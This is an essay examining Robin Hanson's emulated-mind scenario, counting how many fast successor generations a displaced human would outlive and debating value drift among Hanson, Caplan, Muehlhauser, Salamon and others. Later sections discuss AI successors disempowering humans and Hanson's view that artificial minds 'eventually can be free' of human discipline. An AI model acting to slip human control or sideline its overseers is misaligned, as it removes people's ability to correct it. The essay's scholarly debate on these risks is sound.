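# Fast emulated minds and the humans who would outlive their own influence

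## Emulated minds, two clocks and ordinary succession

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human mind into a computer. A scanner would record the cells of one person's brain and the connections between them, and a program would reproduce how those cells pass signals, so that it behaves much as the person would. Nobody has done this for a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in unusual detail what might happen to society if someone did it cheaply, first in the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and then in the book *The Age of Em* (2016). Computers could run such minds far faster than brains run, so many generations of them might succeed one another within a single human lifetime. People whom the new minds had pushed out of work and public life would still be alive to see which of their commitments those minds kept.

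A hypothetical 45-year-old woman runs elections for a county and believes that each person should have one vote. She is a biological human, and she stops working when emulations become cheaper to hire than people. In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* (2017), Hanson says that humans have to retire at once and for good because they cannot compete.

Over the next two years her surroundings change less than she might expect, and her town looks much as it did. Humans live through only days while a typical emulation lives through years, and Hanson concludes that humans have time for only modest changes of habit. The changes she does see come from outside. Wages, interest rates and land rents move, many new products arrive from the emulation economy, and there may be wars. If she owns shares or land, she probably grows richer each month. If she owned little besides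 her ability to work, she depends on insurance or on other people's willingness to share, and Hanson warns that such people may starve.

Most of the emulations live elsewhere, in a few dense cities. She deals with an unrepresentative sample of them. Hanson argues in his blog post *Fast Em Bosses* that emulations who often talk to humans would run at close to human speed, and slow emulations have low status among their own kind. She might learn from them that the cities have dropped the rule she spent her career administering. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by speed would be a feasible replacement. A county of people thinking at human speed would carry very little weight under speed-weighted voting. She is 47, in good health, and has perhaps forty years to live. By then the society that made the change may already have given way to another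 that Hanson declines to guess about.

### Why people would stop working

An emulation (Hanson's word is "em") is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves much as the original person would. Making one requires plenty of cheap, fast computers that work in parallel, scans detailed enough to show which cells are where and what they connect to, and a good model of how each type of brain cell turns input signals into output signals. It does not require a theory of intelligence. In 1994 Hanson compared the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in.

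The comparison also explains why emulations would start out so human. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes an uploaded brain as having your memories, ideas and ways of thinking. The first emulations would therefore keep the loyalties and moral views of particular people. But Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the few hundred or thousand humans who are best at emulation jobs, so their initial views would be those of an elite, not a fair sample of humanity. Any further difference between the election official's values and theirs would have to develop later, as the emulations live, compete and copy one another in a world unlike hers.

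Copying ends human employment. In Hanson's early example, an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied produces a second lawyer with all her training, ready to start that day. As long as a lawyer's fees exceed the cost of running one more copy, somebody gains by making another. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse, copies of the few who accept can fill the whole market. Wages then fall until they barely cover an emulated mind's upkeep, which is too little to feed and house a human. Hanson puts almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once emulators have scanned about a thousand competing workers and found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

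### Two clocks

Objective time is time on an ordinary clock, and subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. The two pass at the same rate for a biological human, but they can differ for an emulation, because its owner can add hardware to run it faster or remove hardware to run it slower.

The speed-up factor, written *k*, is the number of subjective years an emulation lives per objective year, with a biological human at 1:

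subjective time = *k* × objective time

At *k* = 1,000, one objective day holds about 2.7 subjective years. If an emulation running at *k* = 1 makes a copy that runs at *k* = 1,000, the copy is nineteen years older than the original after a week. Hanson calls a mind running at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em, and one at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. The physical world seems slow to a fast mind, because computers take longer to respond, messages take longer to arrive, and distant places feel further away.

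Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, because brain cells signal far more slowly than electronic circuits and a brain does much of its work in parallel. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* illustrates this with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory, because the contents of a mind take up the same room at any speed. Slowing an emulation down therefore stops saving money at some point, since its storage still has to be paid for. Hanson guesses that costs start to rise faster than speed somewhere around a million times human speed.

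None of this settles whether subjective or objective time should count when adding up welfare or votes. Writers on the ethics of digital minds mostly take it as obvious that subjective time matters, and *The subject in subjective time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains with some justification that they rarely argue for it. Weighting votes by speed means using subjective time, though the election official would presumably use objective time.

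### How generations have given way so far

People have always had to hand control to their successors, mostly in the same order. Officials retire or lose their seats. Parents lose authority as their children start to earn a living. Owners keep their land and firms longest, until they die and leave them to heirs. A will can attach conditions to a bequest, but the dead cannot check whether anyone follows the spirit of those conditions.

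Under this arrangement, people tend to lose their influence late in life. They may live another ten or twenty years, but until now they have seen little in that time to disapprove of. *Regulating Infinity* (Hanson 2014) argues that conflict between generations over values has stayed limited because the changes within any one lifetime have been fairly mild. A grandfather may watch his grandchildren stop going to church, or be horrified at how much privacy they have lost to the Internet, an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016). He does not live to see what their own grandchildren reject, and most people die before even their great-grandchildren are old enough to reject anything. A farmer of 1700 who could see how his descendants now marry, worship and govern themselves would probably object to much of it.

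"Fairly mild" is a judgement about the past, and the amount of change in a lifetime has been growing. By Hanson's rough figures, farming economies doubled about once in a thousand years, so they grew by only a few per cent over a long life. Industrial economies have doubled about every fifteen years, or four or five times in a long life. Hanson (2012), commenting on Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's paper *Intelligence Explosion*, says that values have changed faster when economic and technical capacity grew faster. If he is right, old people today already live among more unfamiliar opinions than old people did in 1700, even without emulations.

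### The baseline scenario

In *The Age of Em*, the typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Feasible speeds range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, though Hanson puts the lower limit at a billion times slower in his talk. The economy doubles about every month or perhaps every few weeks. The emulation era, the period in which emulations do most of the work, lasts one or two objective years.

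The doubling time is based on two estimates: how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and how much faster each past era grew than the one before it. The typical speed then follows from the doubling time. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson explained that at 1,000 times human speed a mind lives through about a century while the economy doubles once, and that a century is roughly how long it can work before it grows too fragile to compete with younger minds. A slower mind would see its job change before its career ended. The length of the era also depends on the doubling time. Foraging, farming and industry each saw something like seven to ten doublings, and ten monthly doublings take less than a year.

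So an error in the doubling time would throw off the other estimates too. If the emulation economy took a year to double, the same reasoning would give a typical speed closer to 100 and an era of about a decade. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, thinks monthly doubling is a mistake. Writing for Econlib (2016), he called it an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence.

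The economy and the minds in it speed up by different amounts. In Hanson's account, the emulation economy grows roughly a hundred times faster than ours, so a year or two brings as much change as a century or two would now. The typical emulated mind, however, runs a thousand times faster than a human one, so emulations find their world rather stable, more so than people find the world today. Only the emulations experience this stability. For the election official, the century or two of economic change and the far longer stretch of emulated lives both pass between her forty-fifth and forty-seventh birthdays.

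Humans in this scenario are comfortable but marginal. They start out owning everything from which the new economy grows, and they live off the returns, away from the cities. Their wealth grows quickly, but their share of the total falls. This assumes that emulations keep respecting human property, which Hanson thinks is plausible but not guaranteed. He expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans but not much respect, roughly as people now feel about their ancestors.

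These estimates are all Hanson's, and they depend on his assumptions that emulation arrives and becomes cheap, that markets stay competitive, and that governments regulate lightly. He picked some values because they seemed most likely and others because simple numbers make further analysis easier. He calls many of his conclusions weak guesses and is especially doubtful about those concerning humans, because the edges of a society are harder to predict than its middle.

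He also assumes that emulations will come well before any other software reaches human ability, which he thought might take centuries at past rates of progress. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, expected other software to reach human ability first and leave little reason to build emulations. Progress in artificial intelligence since then has favoured Rutt's view. The scenario is therefore a poorer forecast than it was in 2016, but it is still a usable test case, because the question about succession requires only fast minds that start with human values and slow humans living alongside them.

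### The claim, and four answers to it

Hanson describes a general version of the problem in *Regulating Infinity* that applies even without emulated minds. If people live longer or the world changes faster, more of them will end their lives disapproving of the young and holding a smaller share of influence over them. Emulation is an extreme case of faster change.

The claim is that if emulated minds ran fast enough compared with biological humans, people would lose their influence long before they died, though the two have usually happened close together. Displaced humans, meaning biological people who are no longer needed for work or decisive in public affairs, would live on for decades. In that time, many generations of successors could revise or abandon what the displaced humans had cared about, and the displaced humans would know it.

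People who accept this much still disagree about what follows. Hanson sees a faster version of the conflict that parents and children have always had, and thinks attempts to stop it could easily do more harm than good. Others think someone should secure the successors' values before the successors become too powerful to correct, as Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in the case of artificial intelligence. Hanson also argues that displaced humans can live as owners, protected by the same property and contract law that the emulations need among themselves. Still others doubt that the old would be displaced at all, because minds that need not die could hold on to wealth and office indefinitely. The young would then have to live under values they had not chosen.

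## How a speed gap makes many generations overlap

Suppose an emulated official works for thirty subjective years before a younger one takes over. The faster emulated officials run, the less objective time those thirty years take. A biological human living alongside them still ages at the ordinary rate, so the number of officials she outlasts grows in proportion to their speed.

### Counting the generations

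Let *G* be the length of a generation in subjective years, meaning the time in which one set of active adults replaces the last. Emulations with speed-up factor *k* get through a generation in *G*/*k* objective years. Let *T* be the number of objective years during which the human is alive and the emulated society is running. The number of successor generations she overlaps with is then

*N* = *kT*/*G*

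At the speed Hanson considers typical, 1,000 times human speed, a generation of 30 subjective years lasts about 11 objective days. A two-year emulation era holds about 67 such generations, and the election official is 47 when the last one takes over. Sixty-seven 30-year human generations would reach back from today to the reign of the Roman emperor Tiberius.

The formula and the counts are not Hanson's. They are arithmetic on his estimates of speed and duration, and the 30-year generation is an assumption borrowed from human families. Other speeds give very different results:

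| Speed-up factor *k* | Objective length of one generation | Generations in a two-year era | Generations in forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3 years | 0.7 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 67 | 1,333 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 minutes | 66,667 | 1.3 million |

The first row roughly describes a middle-aged person today, who can expect to see one more generation take over and part of another. A tenfold speed-up makes little difference over two years, but over forty years it produces thirteen generations, which is already far outside human experience. The forty-year column assumes that the emulated society keeps running at the same speed for the rest of the official's life, which Hanson does not claim. He also expects few minds to run at a million times human speed, so the last row is an outer limit.

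The figure of 67 generations is also uncertain. In the book's chapter *Variations*, Hanson has the first emulations run near human speed, then move quickly to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. That speed may later fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. If speed changes over time, the calculation must replace *kT* with the total subjective time a continuously running emulation would experience. A constant speed within Hanson's range of 250 to 4,000 gives between 17 and 267 generations in two years.

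The length of a generation is just as uncertain. It could equal the century-long career that Hanson expects, which would make turnover slower in subjective time than it is among humans. With *G* at 100, two years would contain 20 generations if *k* is 1,000 and five if *k* is only 250. Even five successive generations running a society would be more than anyone now sees between middle age and death.

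Sixty-seven generations of emulations might also contain much less change of personality than sixty-seven generations of humans, and perhaps less change of opinion. Hanson expects retiring workers to give way to slightly younger versions of themselves, trained in slightly newer ways. According to his chapter summaries, emulations could also archive themselves every few subjective minutes. So if one of the few hundred people behind most emulations believed in equal votes when she was scanned, somebody could start a fresh copy of her with that belief fifty generations later. Employers would still prefer copies with up-to-date training, though, and that training might give the copies newer opinions.

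Turnover would also vary with rank. Hanson expects managers to run faster than other workers, and speeds to cluster in classes about eight times apart. If managers ran one class above the typical worker, at 8,000 times human speed, a generation of them would last about 33 hours, and two years would hold more than 500 generations. Emulations who deal with humans would run at close to human speed. The official could know one of these for decades as a near contemporary, though that emulation would, like her, be watching the fast cities from outside.

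### How much each generation changes

A count of generations leaves out how much happens in each. Economic growth is one rough measure of that, and Hanson's scenario supplies figures for it. If the economy doubles *r* times per objective year, a human who watches for *T* years sees *rT* doublings. A generation of emulations lasts *G*/*k* objective years, so it sees *rG*/*k* doublings. Multiply that by the number of generations and the speed-up cancels:

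(*kT*/*G*) × (*rG*/*k*) = *rT*

For a given rate of growth, faster minds spread the same total change over more generations without increasing how much change a human sees.

This would be misleading if faster minds made the economy grow proportionally faster, but Hanson thinks they would not. He attributes most of the faster growth to factories that can make workers as quickly as they make machines, and says running the workers faster should add little. A human economy that doubles its machines without adding people to operate them gets much less than double the output.

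With Hanson's monthly doubling, *r* is 12. Today's economy doubles about once in 15 years, so the official sees growth 180 times faster than today's (Hanson's rounder figure is about a hundred). The economy grows 4,096-fold in one year. In two years it doubles 24 times, about as many times as it did in the foraging, farming and industrial eras combined. An emulation era of only ten doublings, closer to the number in each earlier era, would last ten months and span about 28 generations.

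Hanson's typical emulation lives through roughly a century, or more exactly about 83 subjective years, while the economy doubles once. By the emulation's own clock, the economy grows by about 0.8 per cent a year, compared with 4.7 per cent for people today. Over a generation of 30 subjective years, that is 0.36 of a doubling, so each generation inherits an economy about 28 per cent larger than the previous one did. For human generations 30 years apart, the economy now doubles twice, growing by a factor of four. These comparisons are again arithmetic on Hanson's numbers, but they agree with his conclusion that emulations would find their world more stable than we find ours.

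The official would find it frantic. If emulated legislators spent a subjective year debating whether to drop the rule of one vote each, the debate would take less than nine objective hours. It could start after she went to bed and end before breakfast. In a passage of the book that Bryan Caplan quotes for Econlib, Hanson says humans could watch recordings of selected fast events but could not take part in them. Even watching would leave her further behind, because an hour of recorded debate would take her an hour to see, and the legislators would live through another six weeks in that time.

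In his talk, Hanson describes how the world seems to a fast emulation and a slow one, which may be identical apart from their speed. To the fast one, almost everything is like granite, with a few tunnels where it can get anything to move. For the slow one, it is as if it lives among buzzing insects and has to be careful where it puts its fingers.

Much of this still holds if Hanson is wrong about monthly doubling. Because he ties the typical emulation speed to the doubling time, each doubling takes about a hundred subjective years, whether it takes a month or a year of ordinary time. Ten doublings therefore span a little over thirty 30-year generations. With yearly doubling, the official would have seen them all pass by age 55.

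Caplan expects much slower growth than that, interpreting "much faster" growth as a few extra percentage points a year. If emulation raised growth from 4.7 to 8 per cent, the economy would double about every nine years. An emulation would then need to run at about 11 times human speed to fit a century's career into one doubling. At that speed, the official would still overlap with about 15 generations in her remaining forty years. Caplan's more serious objection is that she would not be displaced, because he thinks humans would own the emulations and stay in charge.

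### What the change is a change in

None of these figures directly measures how far values would move. Estimating that from doublings or generations requires an assumption about what changes values, and the two most obvious assumptions give estimates that differ several-fold.

Suppose first that values change in step with economic growth. Hanson says that new habits and attitudes come less from moral progress than people think, and more from adapting to new situations. A society whose situation changes slowly would then have little reason to revise its opinions, however many years its members live through. If the economy doubles every month, one objective year would bring roughly 180 years' worth of value change at today's pace.

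Alternatively, values may change with subjective time. People can change their minds even when their circumstances stay the same. They argue, grow bored with old ideals, imitate whoever is admired, and teach their successors a slightly different version of what they were taught. All of this takes lived time, and at *k* = 1,000 emulations live through a thousand years in one objective year.

Hanson has argued both from economic growth and from subjective time. His 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* ties value change to growth, so its argument depends only on *rT*, the number of doublings in a lifetime, and does not require fast minds. But in defending the emulation era as long enough to be worth studying, he has counted ten doublings as at least ten subjective centuries and called that plenty of time for cultural and social change. He may well believe that both matter, but his account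 does not settle how much weight each should get.

The two answers differ by a factor of about six, and his rule for choosing the speed keeps the factor near that size at any rate of growth. A doubling takes about a century of emulated experience, compared with 15 years of ours. For the official, the difference may not matter much, since either 180 or 1,000 years' worth of change would probably move the cities far from what she believes. It matters a good deal for the emulations. If values follow growth, a 30-year generation brings only about five years' worth of change by our standards, so successive generations would agree with one another more than parents and children do now. If values follow subjective time, each generation would differ from the last about as much as ours do.

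So the emulations could drop the official's voting rule without any of them feeling that they had dropped much. The first generation might give faster minds slightly more say on technical questions. The second might extend the practice to budgets, and the third might stop holding the old kind of election because so few people still voted. Each generation would have made a small change to what it inherited, so only someone who had lived through all the changes would see that a commitment was being abandoned.

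Estimates based on subjective time also depend on how long the era seems to last. *The Age of Em* says that it may seem like several millennia to typical emulations. At the book's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, its estimated duration of one or two years would be 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years. Reaching 3,000 in two years would take a speed of 1,500, which is above Hanson's central estimate but within the factor of four he allows. As a measure of value drift, "several millennia" is therefore probably too high by a factor of two or more.

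Both 180 and 1,000 may also be too high. If values change mainly because new people replace old ones, long careers would slow that change. At *k* = 1,000, century-long careers allow ten replacements per objective year. If each replacement changed values as much as one 30-year cycle of human replacement, a year would bring 300 years' worth of change, well below the 1,000 estimated from subjective time.

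The growth estimate has a different weakness. Hanson attributes much of the value change of the last few centuries to rising wealth, which led people away from the conformity and strict religion of farming societies. Emulations do not become richer, because their wages stay close to subsistence, so Hanson predicts that they would return to something like farmers' attitudes, with more religion and less democracy. Poverty could cause one large shift near the beginning, and values might then change little as long as the poverty lasted. The official would see her commitments rejected within the first few generations, but the sixty after that might differ very little from one another. The number of generations therefore cannot by itself show how much values would change.

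### Slowing down instead of stopping

In Hanson's scenario, faster successors would displace retired emulations as well as biological humans. Hanson explains in a question-and-answer piece for MIT that emulations must retire to a slower speed at the end of their century-long careers.

Retired emulated minds slow down because running faster costs more money. The cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, so a given sum buys about the same number of subjective years at any speed. The retiree can choose only how much calendar time those years span.

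Take an emulation that has saved enough for ten more subjective years. If it goes on running at 1,000, its money lasts less than four objective days, about a third of a 30-year generation. If it slows to 10, the same money lasts a full objective year, in which 33 generations go by. In general, a retiree who can pay for *S* subjective years at speed *k*′ overlaps with

*N* = *kS*/(*k*′*G*)

generations of workers running at speed *k*, provided that the society lasts that long. This formula, like the first, is arithmetic and not Hanson's. It also ignores any return on the retiree's savings, which could be large in an economy that doubles monthly and would stretch them further.

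A retired emulation running at speed 10 ages one year while its former colleagues, still at 1,000, live through a hundred. One of their century-long careers therefore begins and ends in each year the retiree experiences. An emulation that finished its career 37 days into a two-year era would be only about nineteen years older when the era ended, and nineteen more sets of workers would have come and gone. For a human at *k* = 1, ten such careers would pass in each year of her life.

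In his blog post *The Ghosts Of Em* (2015), Hanson compares these retirees to ghosts. They may spend much of their time watching and judging the emulations who still work. They have less awareness, wealth, status and influence than the workers, and respond more slowly when spoken to. Workers may see them only by switching to a special view of a shared space. Hanson adds that ignoring them is usually wise, since it is usually possible. Some would have chosen this life, while others would have slid into it because their careers or investments failed and they could no longer afford to run fast.

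A slow retiree has some advantages over the election official. It worked in the fast society for a century and helped to shape the generation that followed. If it had the money, it could also buy more hardware and speed up for an afternoon to take part in a debate. The official could not do that without becoming an emulation herself.

The two are otherwise in the same position. Neither can work at a competitive wage, and both depend on the stability of a society that can go through a civil war in what seems to them a few days. Hanson treats humans as the naturally slow case when he discusses how long a slow retiree can expect to live. Both also depend on people they cannot supervise. When an audience member at his talk asked what would go wrong in the emulated world, Hanson's examples included retirement homes that fail to look after slow residents as promised, while nobody outside pays close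 attention.

Storage costs limit how far slowing down can extend what an emulated mind lives to see, because below a certain speed, slowing further saves almost nothing. Katja Grace estimated that speed for AI Impacts from the relative prices of memory and computing. Her middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed, and she remarked that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying." A mind running that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

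A two-year emulation era would last about six thousandths of a second for such a mind, less time than a person needs to notice a sound. By the formula, it would overlap with all 67 generations, but it would see none of them. To live to see their commitments dropped, someone must survive alongside their successors and have enough subjective time to find out what those successors are doing. The official has two full subjective years, and a retiree at speed 10 has up to twenty. Both can follow the news, at least in summary, and both would still be there when the era ended. Hanson says that humans and retired emulations will care greatly about what replaces it.

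## The view that this is an old conflict made faster

Hanson thinks the election official would face an old problem. Old people have long had to live with stronger successors whose opinions they dislike, and she would have to live with many more of them. He made this case in a short 2012 reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*, published in the anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*. They had warned about artificial intelligence in particular. Hanson answered that their fears depend little on whether the successors are artificial, or even on how intelligent they are.

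### The argument from accelerating change

His argument has four premises:

1. Humanity's total capacity has consistently grown. Long ago the growth went into larger populations, and lately it has gone into higher incomes as well.
2. That growth has sped up, mostly in a few big jumps: from primates to humans, from humans to farmers, and from farmers to industry.
3. Values, judged by what people say and do, have changed too, and they changed faster when capacity grew faster. Genes carried many of the early changes, and culture carries most of them now.
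4. People's lives have not become shorter.

One lifetime therefore spans more change than it used to, both in what people can do and in what they care about. Older people increasingly live alongside younger people who have more power and whose values they dislike. Parents have always tried to prevent this by teaching their children to think as they do, and Hanson says they have had modest success.

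Hanson rewrites a passage by Muehlhauser and Salamon to show that the argument barely depends on machines. They feared machines that would surpass humans at manufacturing, science, charm and strategy, and might destroy what humans value as a side effect of pursuing something else. Hanson replaces the machines with "descendants" and the humans with "we", and the passage still makes sense.

Hanson restated the argument in 2023, when ChatGPT had made many people afraid of artificial intelligence. This time he assumed that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed roughly in step with technology and the economy for 100,000 years, and that those rates of change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If the economy now doubles every 15 to 20 years, a fiftyfold increase would mean a doubling about every four or five months. A person would then see more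 doublings in two years than in a long life today. Hanson hopes the old can retire in peace on their investments, but he says this is far from assured.

The fiftyfold figure is the weakest of these assumptions, and Caplan's complaint about monthly doubling applies to it too. A smaller increase would still give old people more to dislike than their grandparents had. In a later post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson says that ancestors have usually made great sacrifices to help the descendants who later overruled them, and he expects that to continue.

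If values change in step with growth, working emulations would experience little of this conflict, because their economy grows slowly in their subjective time. Biological humans and retired emulations would experience nearly all of it.

### Whether the kind of successor matters

Hanson's premises are a good reason to expect the old to disagree with whoever comes next. But in every observed case, humans disagreed with other humans raised by their own society. Replacing "machines" with "descendants" shows that people could express the same fear about either, but not that the fear is equally likely to come true in both cases.

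Hanson tries to close this gap by arguing that artificial minds really are descendants. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. For at least ten thousand years, he says, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving artificial minds human tendencies such as friendship, laughter, law and democracy, which those minds will tend to pass on when they help build better ones. Hanson concludes that fighting them because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake. He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber those who stayed. No such settlers exist yet, and the first would be descendants of people on Earth.

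Rob Bensinger, who reposted the 2012 comment, replied that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but that this would not be a reason to apply the same policies to them as to children. He wants a specific argument that artificial minds are like descendants in the ways that matter.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson accepts both examples. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that an earlier, similar thing helped to cause. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those are technically descendants too. So are the stages of a nuclear chain reaction, the copies of a virus, and the novels that your novel inspires. Most of these are poor descendants, because they share little with you or their line soon ends. The descendants most worth indulging inherit more of your features, need your support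 most, do the least harm to your other descendants, and are likely to reproduce and spread in many different circumstances.

This answers the charge that Hanson is using a metaphor, but it abandons most of the claim Bensinger disputed. If a bomb can have descendants, being a descendant is no reason to be trusted. Whether to trust a particular successor then depends on how well it meets Hanson's criteria, one of which is how much it harms our other descendants. Muehlhauser and Salamon were asking much the same thing.

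A commenter on the post also objects that people care about biological children because instinct and tradition have taught them to, and that defining "children" more broadly does not make them care about machines. Hanson gives his best answer in a conversation with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson argues that creatures loyal to their lineage will win out over creatures loyal to their present form. He may well be right, but a prediction about which preferences will survive gives someone who dislikes those preferences no obvious reason to adopt them.

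The larger disagreement is about how much values can change. Another commenter on Bensinger's repost thinks human generations have differed over fairly small things, such as which god to believe in, whereas an artificial mind might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Humans have also seldom had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

Hanson doubts that human descendants are much safer than artificial intelligence. In *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* (2026), he reports asking many people who fear AI why they do not worry in the same way about future humans. Most told him that niceness is deeply embedded in human DNA, which changes very slowly. Hanson thinks culture sets most of the values we admire in the people around us, and he cites the Aztecs as an example of how alien human values can be.

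Mowshowitz told Hanson that an average ancient Greek would be shocked by our world at first but would come to approve of much of it. Hanson replied with a list of things the Greek might still object to, including our neglect of his gods, his family line and his elders. They can't test this on an ancient Greek, but an emulated society could try something close to it by waking an archived mind from fifty generations earlier and seeing whether it came to approve of the new world.

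Even if Hanson is right that human values could eventually drift as far as any machine's, the kind of successor would still matter to people alive at the time. The official has perhaps forty years left, so it matters to her where her successors' values start and how far they move before she dies. She would be much better off with successors whose values start close to hers and drift than with successors whose values start far away. Hanson expects early artificial minds to be a lot like us. If he is wrong about that, showing that everyone's values drift in the long run will not help her.

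### When the successors are emulations

Emulations start about as close to human values as any successor could. One commenter on Bensinger's repost says Hanson's argument makes sense as a reply to someone terrified of emulations, but that designed machines have a "value loading problem" that emulations do not. Value loading means getting the intended values into a mind. A scan of the official's brain would capture her belief in equal votes without anyone having to define it.

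Bensinger's objection is therefore much weaker. An emulation resembles the person it came from more closely than her children do. The appeal to DNA no longer separates humans from their successors either, because a good scan includes whatever DNA contributed to the brain's wiring. But this protects the official less than it would if her successors were children, because employers choosing which minds to copy, and emulators adjusting those minds, could change inborn temperament far faster than natural selection changes DNA.

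Her successors' human starting point would also matter less to her because they live so fast. In the last conversation Lantz paraphrases, Hanson tells the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that even a world of only emulations would keep evolving. Aaronson cares most about pace. He thinks people could accept a change of 1 per cent in each generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different, but would worry much more about an abrupt takeover, partly because they would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

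Emulations could keep to his 1 per cent and still alarm him. If each of the 67 generations in a two-year era replaced 1 per cent of the values it inherited, about half of the original values would be gone by the end of the era. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to measure values so precisely. No generation of emulations would have lived through an abrupt change, but the official would have seen about half of the original values disappear between the ages of 45 and 47.

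Another objection hardly depends on values. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed humans to take part. Once machines can fill those roles more competitively, institutions can grow without looking after people, and decision-makers who keep humans involved lose out to those who do not. They were writing about artificial intelligence, but their argument applies to any better and cheaper substitute for people, including emulations.

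Past conflicts between generations are a poor guide here. When younger generations took over in the past, they still needed food, housing and clean water, so a government that served them also served the old. Emulations need computer hardware, electricity and cooling instead. They could be fond of the official and share many of her opinions, yet still run a city without needing her work or her vote.

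### From welcoming change to fearing drift

In the conversations Lantz paraphrases, Hanson is fairly cheerful about strange successors. He tells Katja Grace that he fears a civilisation that stays at home and slowly decays because it is afraid of what it might become. He would rather have descendants who spread across the galaxies, even if they are very weird by our standards and hold very different values.

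Hanson is now much gloomier about changes in human culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed him, describes his writing as getting "bleaker and more desperate" over several years. At the Manifest conference in 2024 he said he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem", according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) worried that reason does little to drive today's rapid changes in cultural norms.

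Hanson explains the problem in *Our Big Oops*. Cultures improve much as species do. Different groups try different customs, and groups whose customs work tend to survive and be copied. This requires plenty of variety, strong selection, and a world that changes slowly enough for selection to keep up. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that went wrong. Today, he says, one elite culture dominates the world, cultures rarely die, and the economy doubles in less than twenty years.

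Firms can still test new products and drop the failures. But a single family or town cannot easily vary the norms that a whole society enforces, so those norms drift with little to correct them. Hanson calls this drift maladaptive, meaning it makes a culture less likely to last. His main example is falling fertility. He expects population and innovation to decline, and fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish to take over within a few centuries.

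The forecast is open to doubt. Hanson's interviewer considers the predicted fall in innovation its weakest part and points out that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, says his own results "are not a forecast". A commenter on *AI is Acceleration* objects that if an adaptive culture is one that lasts, the peasant cultures were not adaptive, since modern culture replaced them.

Hanson still supports some kinds of change. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, from October 2026, he recommends changing "hows but not whys", meaning that people should keep experimenting with means but be conservative about their basic goals. Yet nine days earlier, in *Beware Othering AIs*, he compared artificial minds to children and wrote that they may need discipline now, but "eventually they can be free". So he wants humans to keep their basic values while letting their artificial successors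 change theirs.

He can defend this because he objects to change that nothing tests. Artificial minds or emulations on subsistence wages would face strong competition, and customs that worked badly would do them serious harm. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is "a bit more optimistic" about ending drift if either kind of mind arrives before our civilisation falls. People might let markets shape these minds' cultures even if they refuse to let markets shape human culture. *Our Big Oops* adds the condition that the new minds must be free to develop their cultures independently of ours.

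It is less clear that emulations would have enough variety. Most would be copies of a few hundred people, and Hanson partly blames today's drift on many cultures merging into one. If the emulated cities shared a single elite culture, a bad norm could spread through all of them before any rival showed what was wrong with it.

His proposed remedies for humans are also hard to reconcile with his earlier warnings. In 2012 he compared people who want to control their successors' values to political totalitarians. *The End Of Culture* proposes replacing accidental cultural change with deliberate steering, and changing common values so that people care more about adaptation. He would let markets do much of the steering, but he would still be trying to decide what later generations care about.

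Even if competition made the emulations' culture adaptive, the official might hate it. A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asks why humans would want artificial minds to have more adaptive cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. In *Five Slogans*, Hanson lists democracy among the features of today's culture that may disappear, and says that people who want such features to last must mix them into cultures that can survive. The official's rule of one vote each would therefore have to help an emulated city compete, but Hanson thinks it would work badly there.

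## The view that successors' values should be secured first

If the election official doesn't want competition to decide whether equal votes survive, she could try to influence what emulations care about before anyone makes them. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue for this kind of preparation in the chapter on artificial intelligence that prompted Hanson's 2012 comment. They expect people to have very little control over minds far more capable than their own, and conclude that people must get those minds' values right beforehand.

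### Why bargaining would come too late

Muehlhauser and Salamon compare us to apes who watched humans invent fire, farming and guns and then take over the planet. They note that no single ape saw all of this happen, whereas we might see machines become dominant within one human lifetime. Machines that far surpassed us would have no more reason to negotiate with us than we have to negotiate with dolphins.

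Hanson quotes them as adding that people could offer nothing their successors could not produce more effectively themselves. The published chapter does not contain that clause. Muehlhauser had invited comments on an unpublished version in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, so Hanson may have been quoting an earlier text. The missing clause matters for emulations because they would speak the official's language. Dolphins cannot bargain with us partly because they cannot talk to us, but if the official could not bargain with emulations, it would be because she had nothing they wanted.

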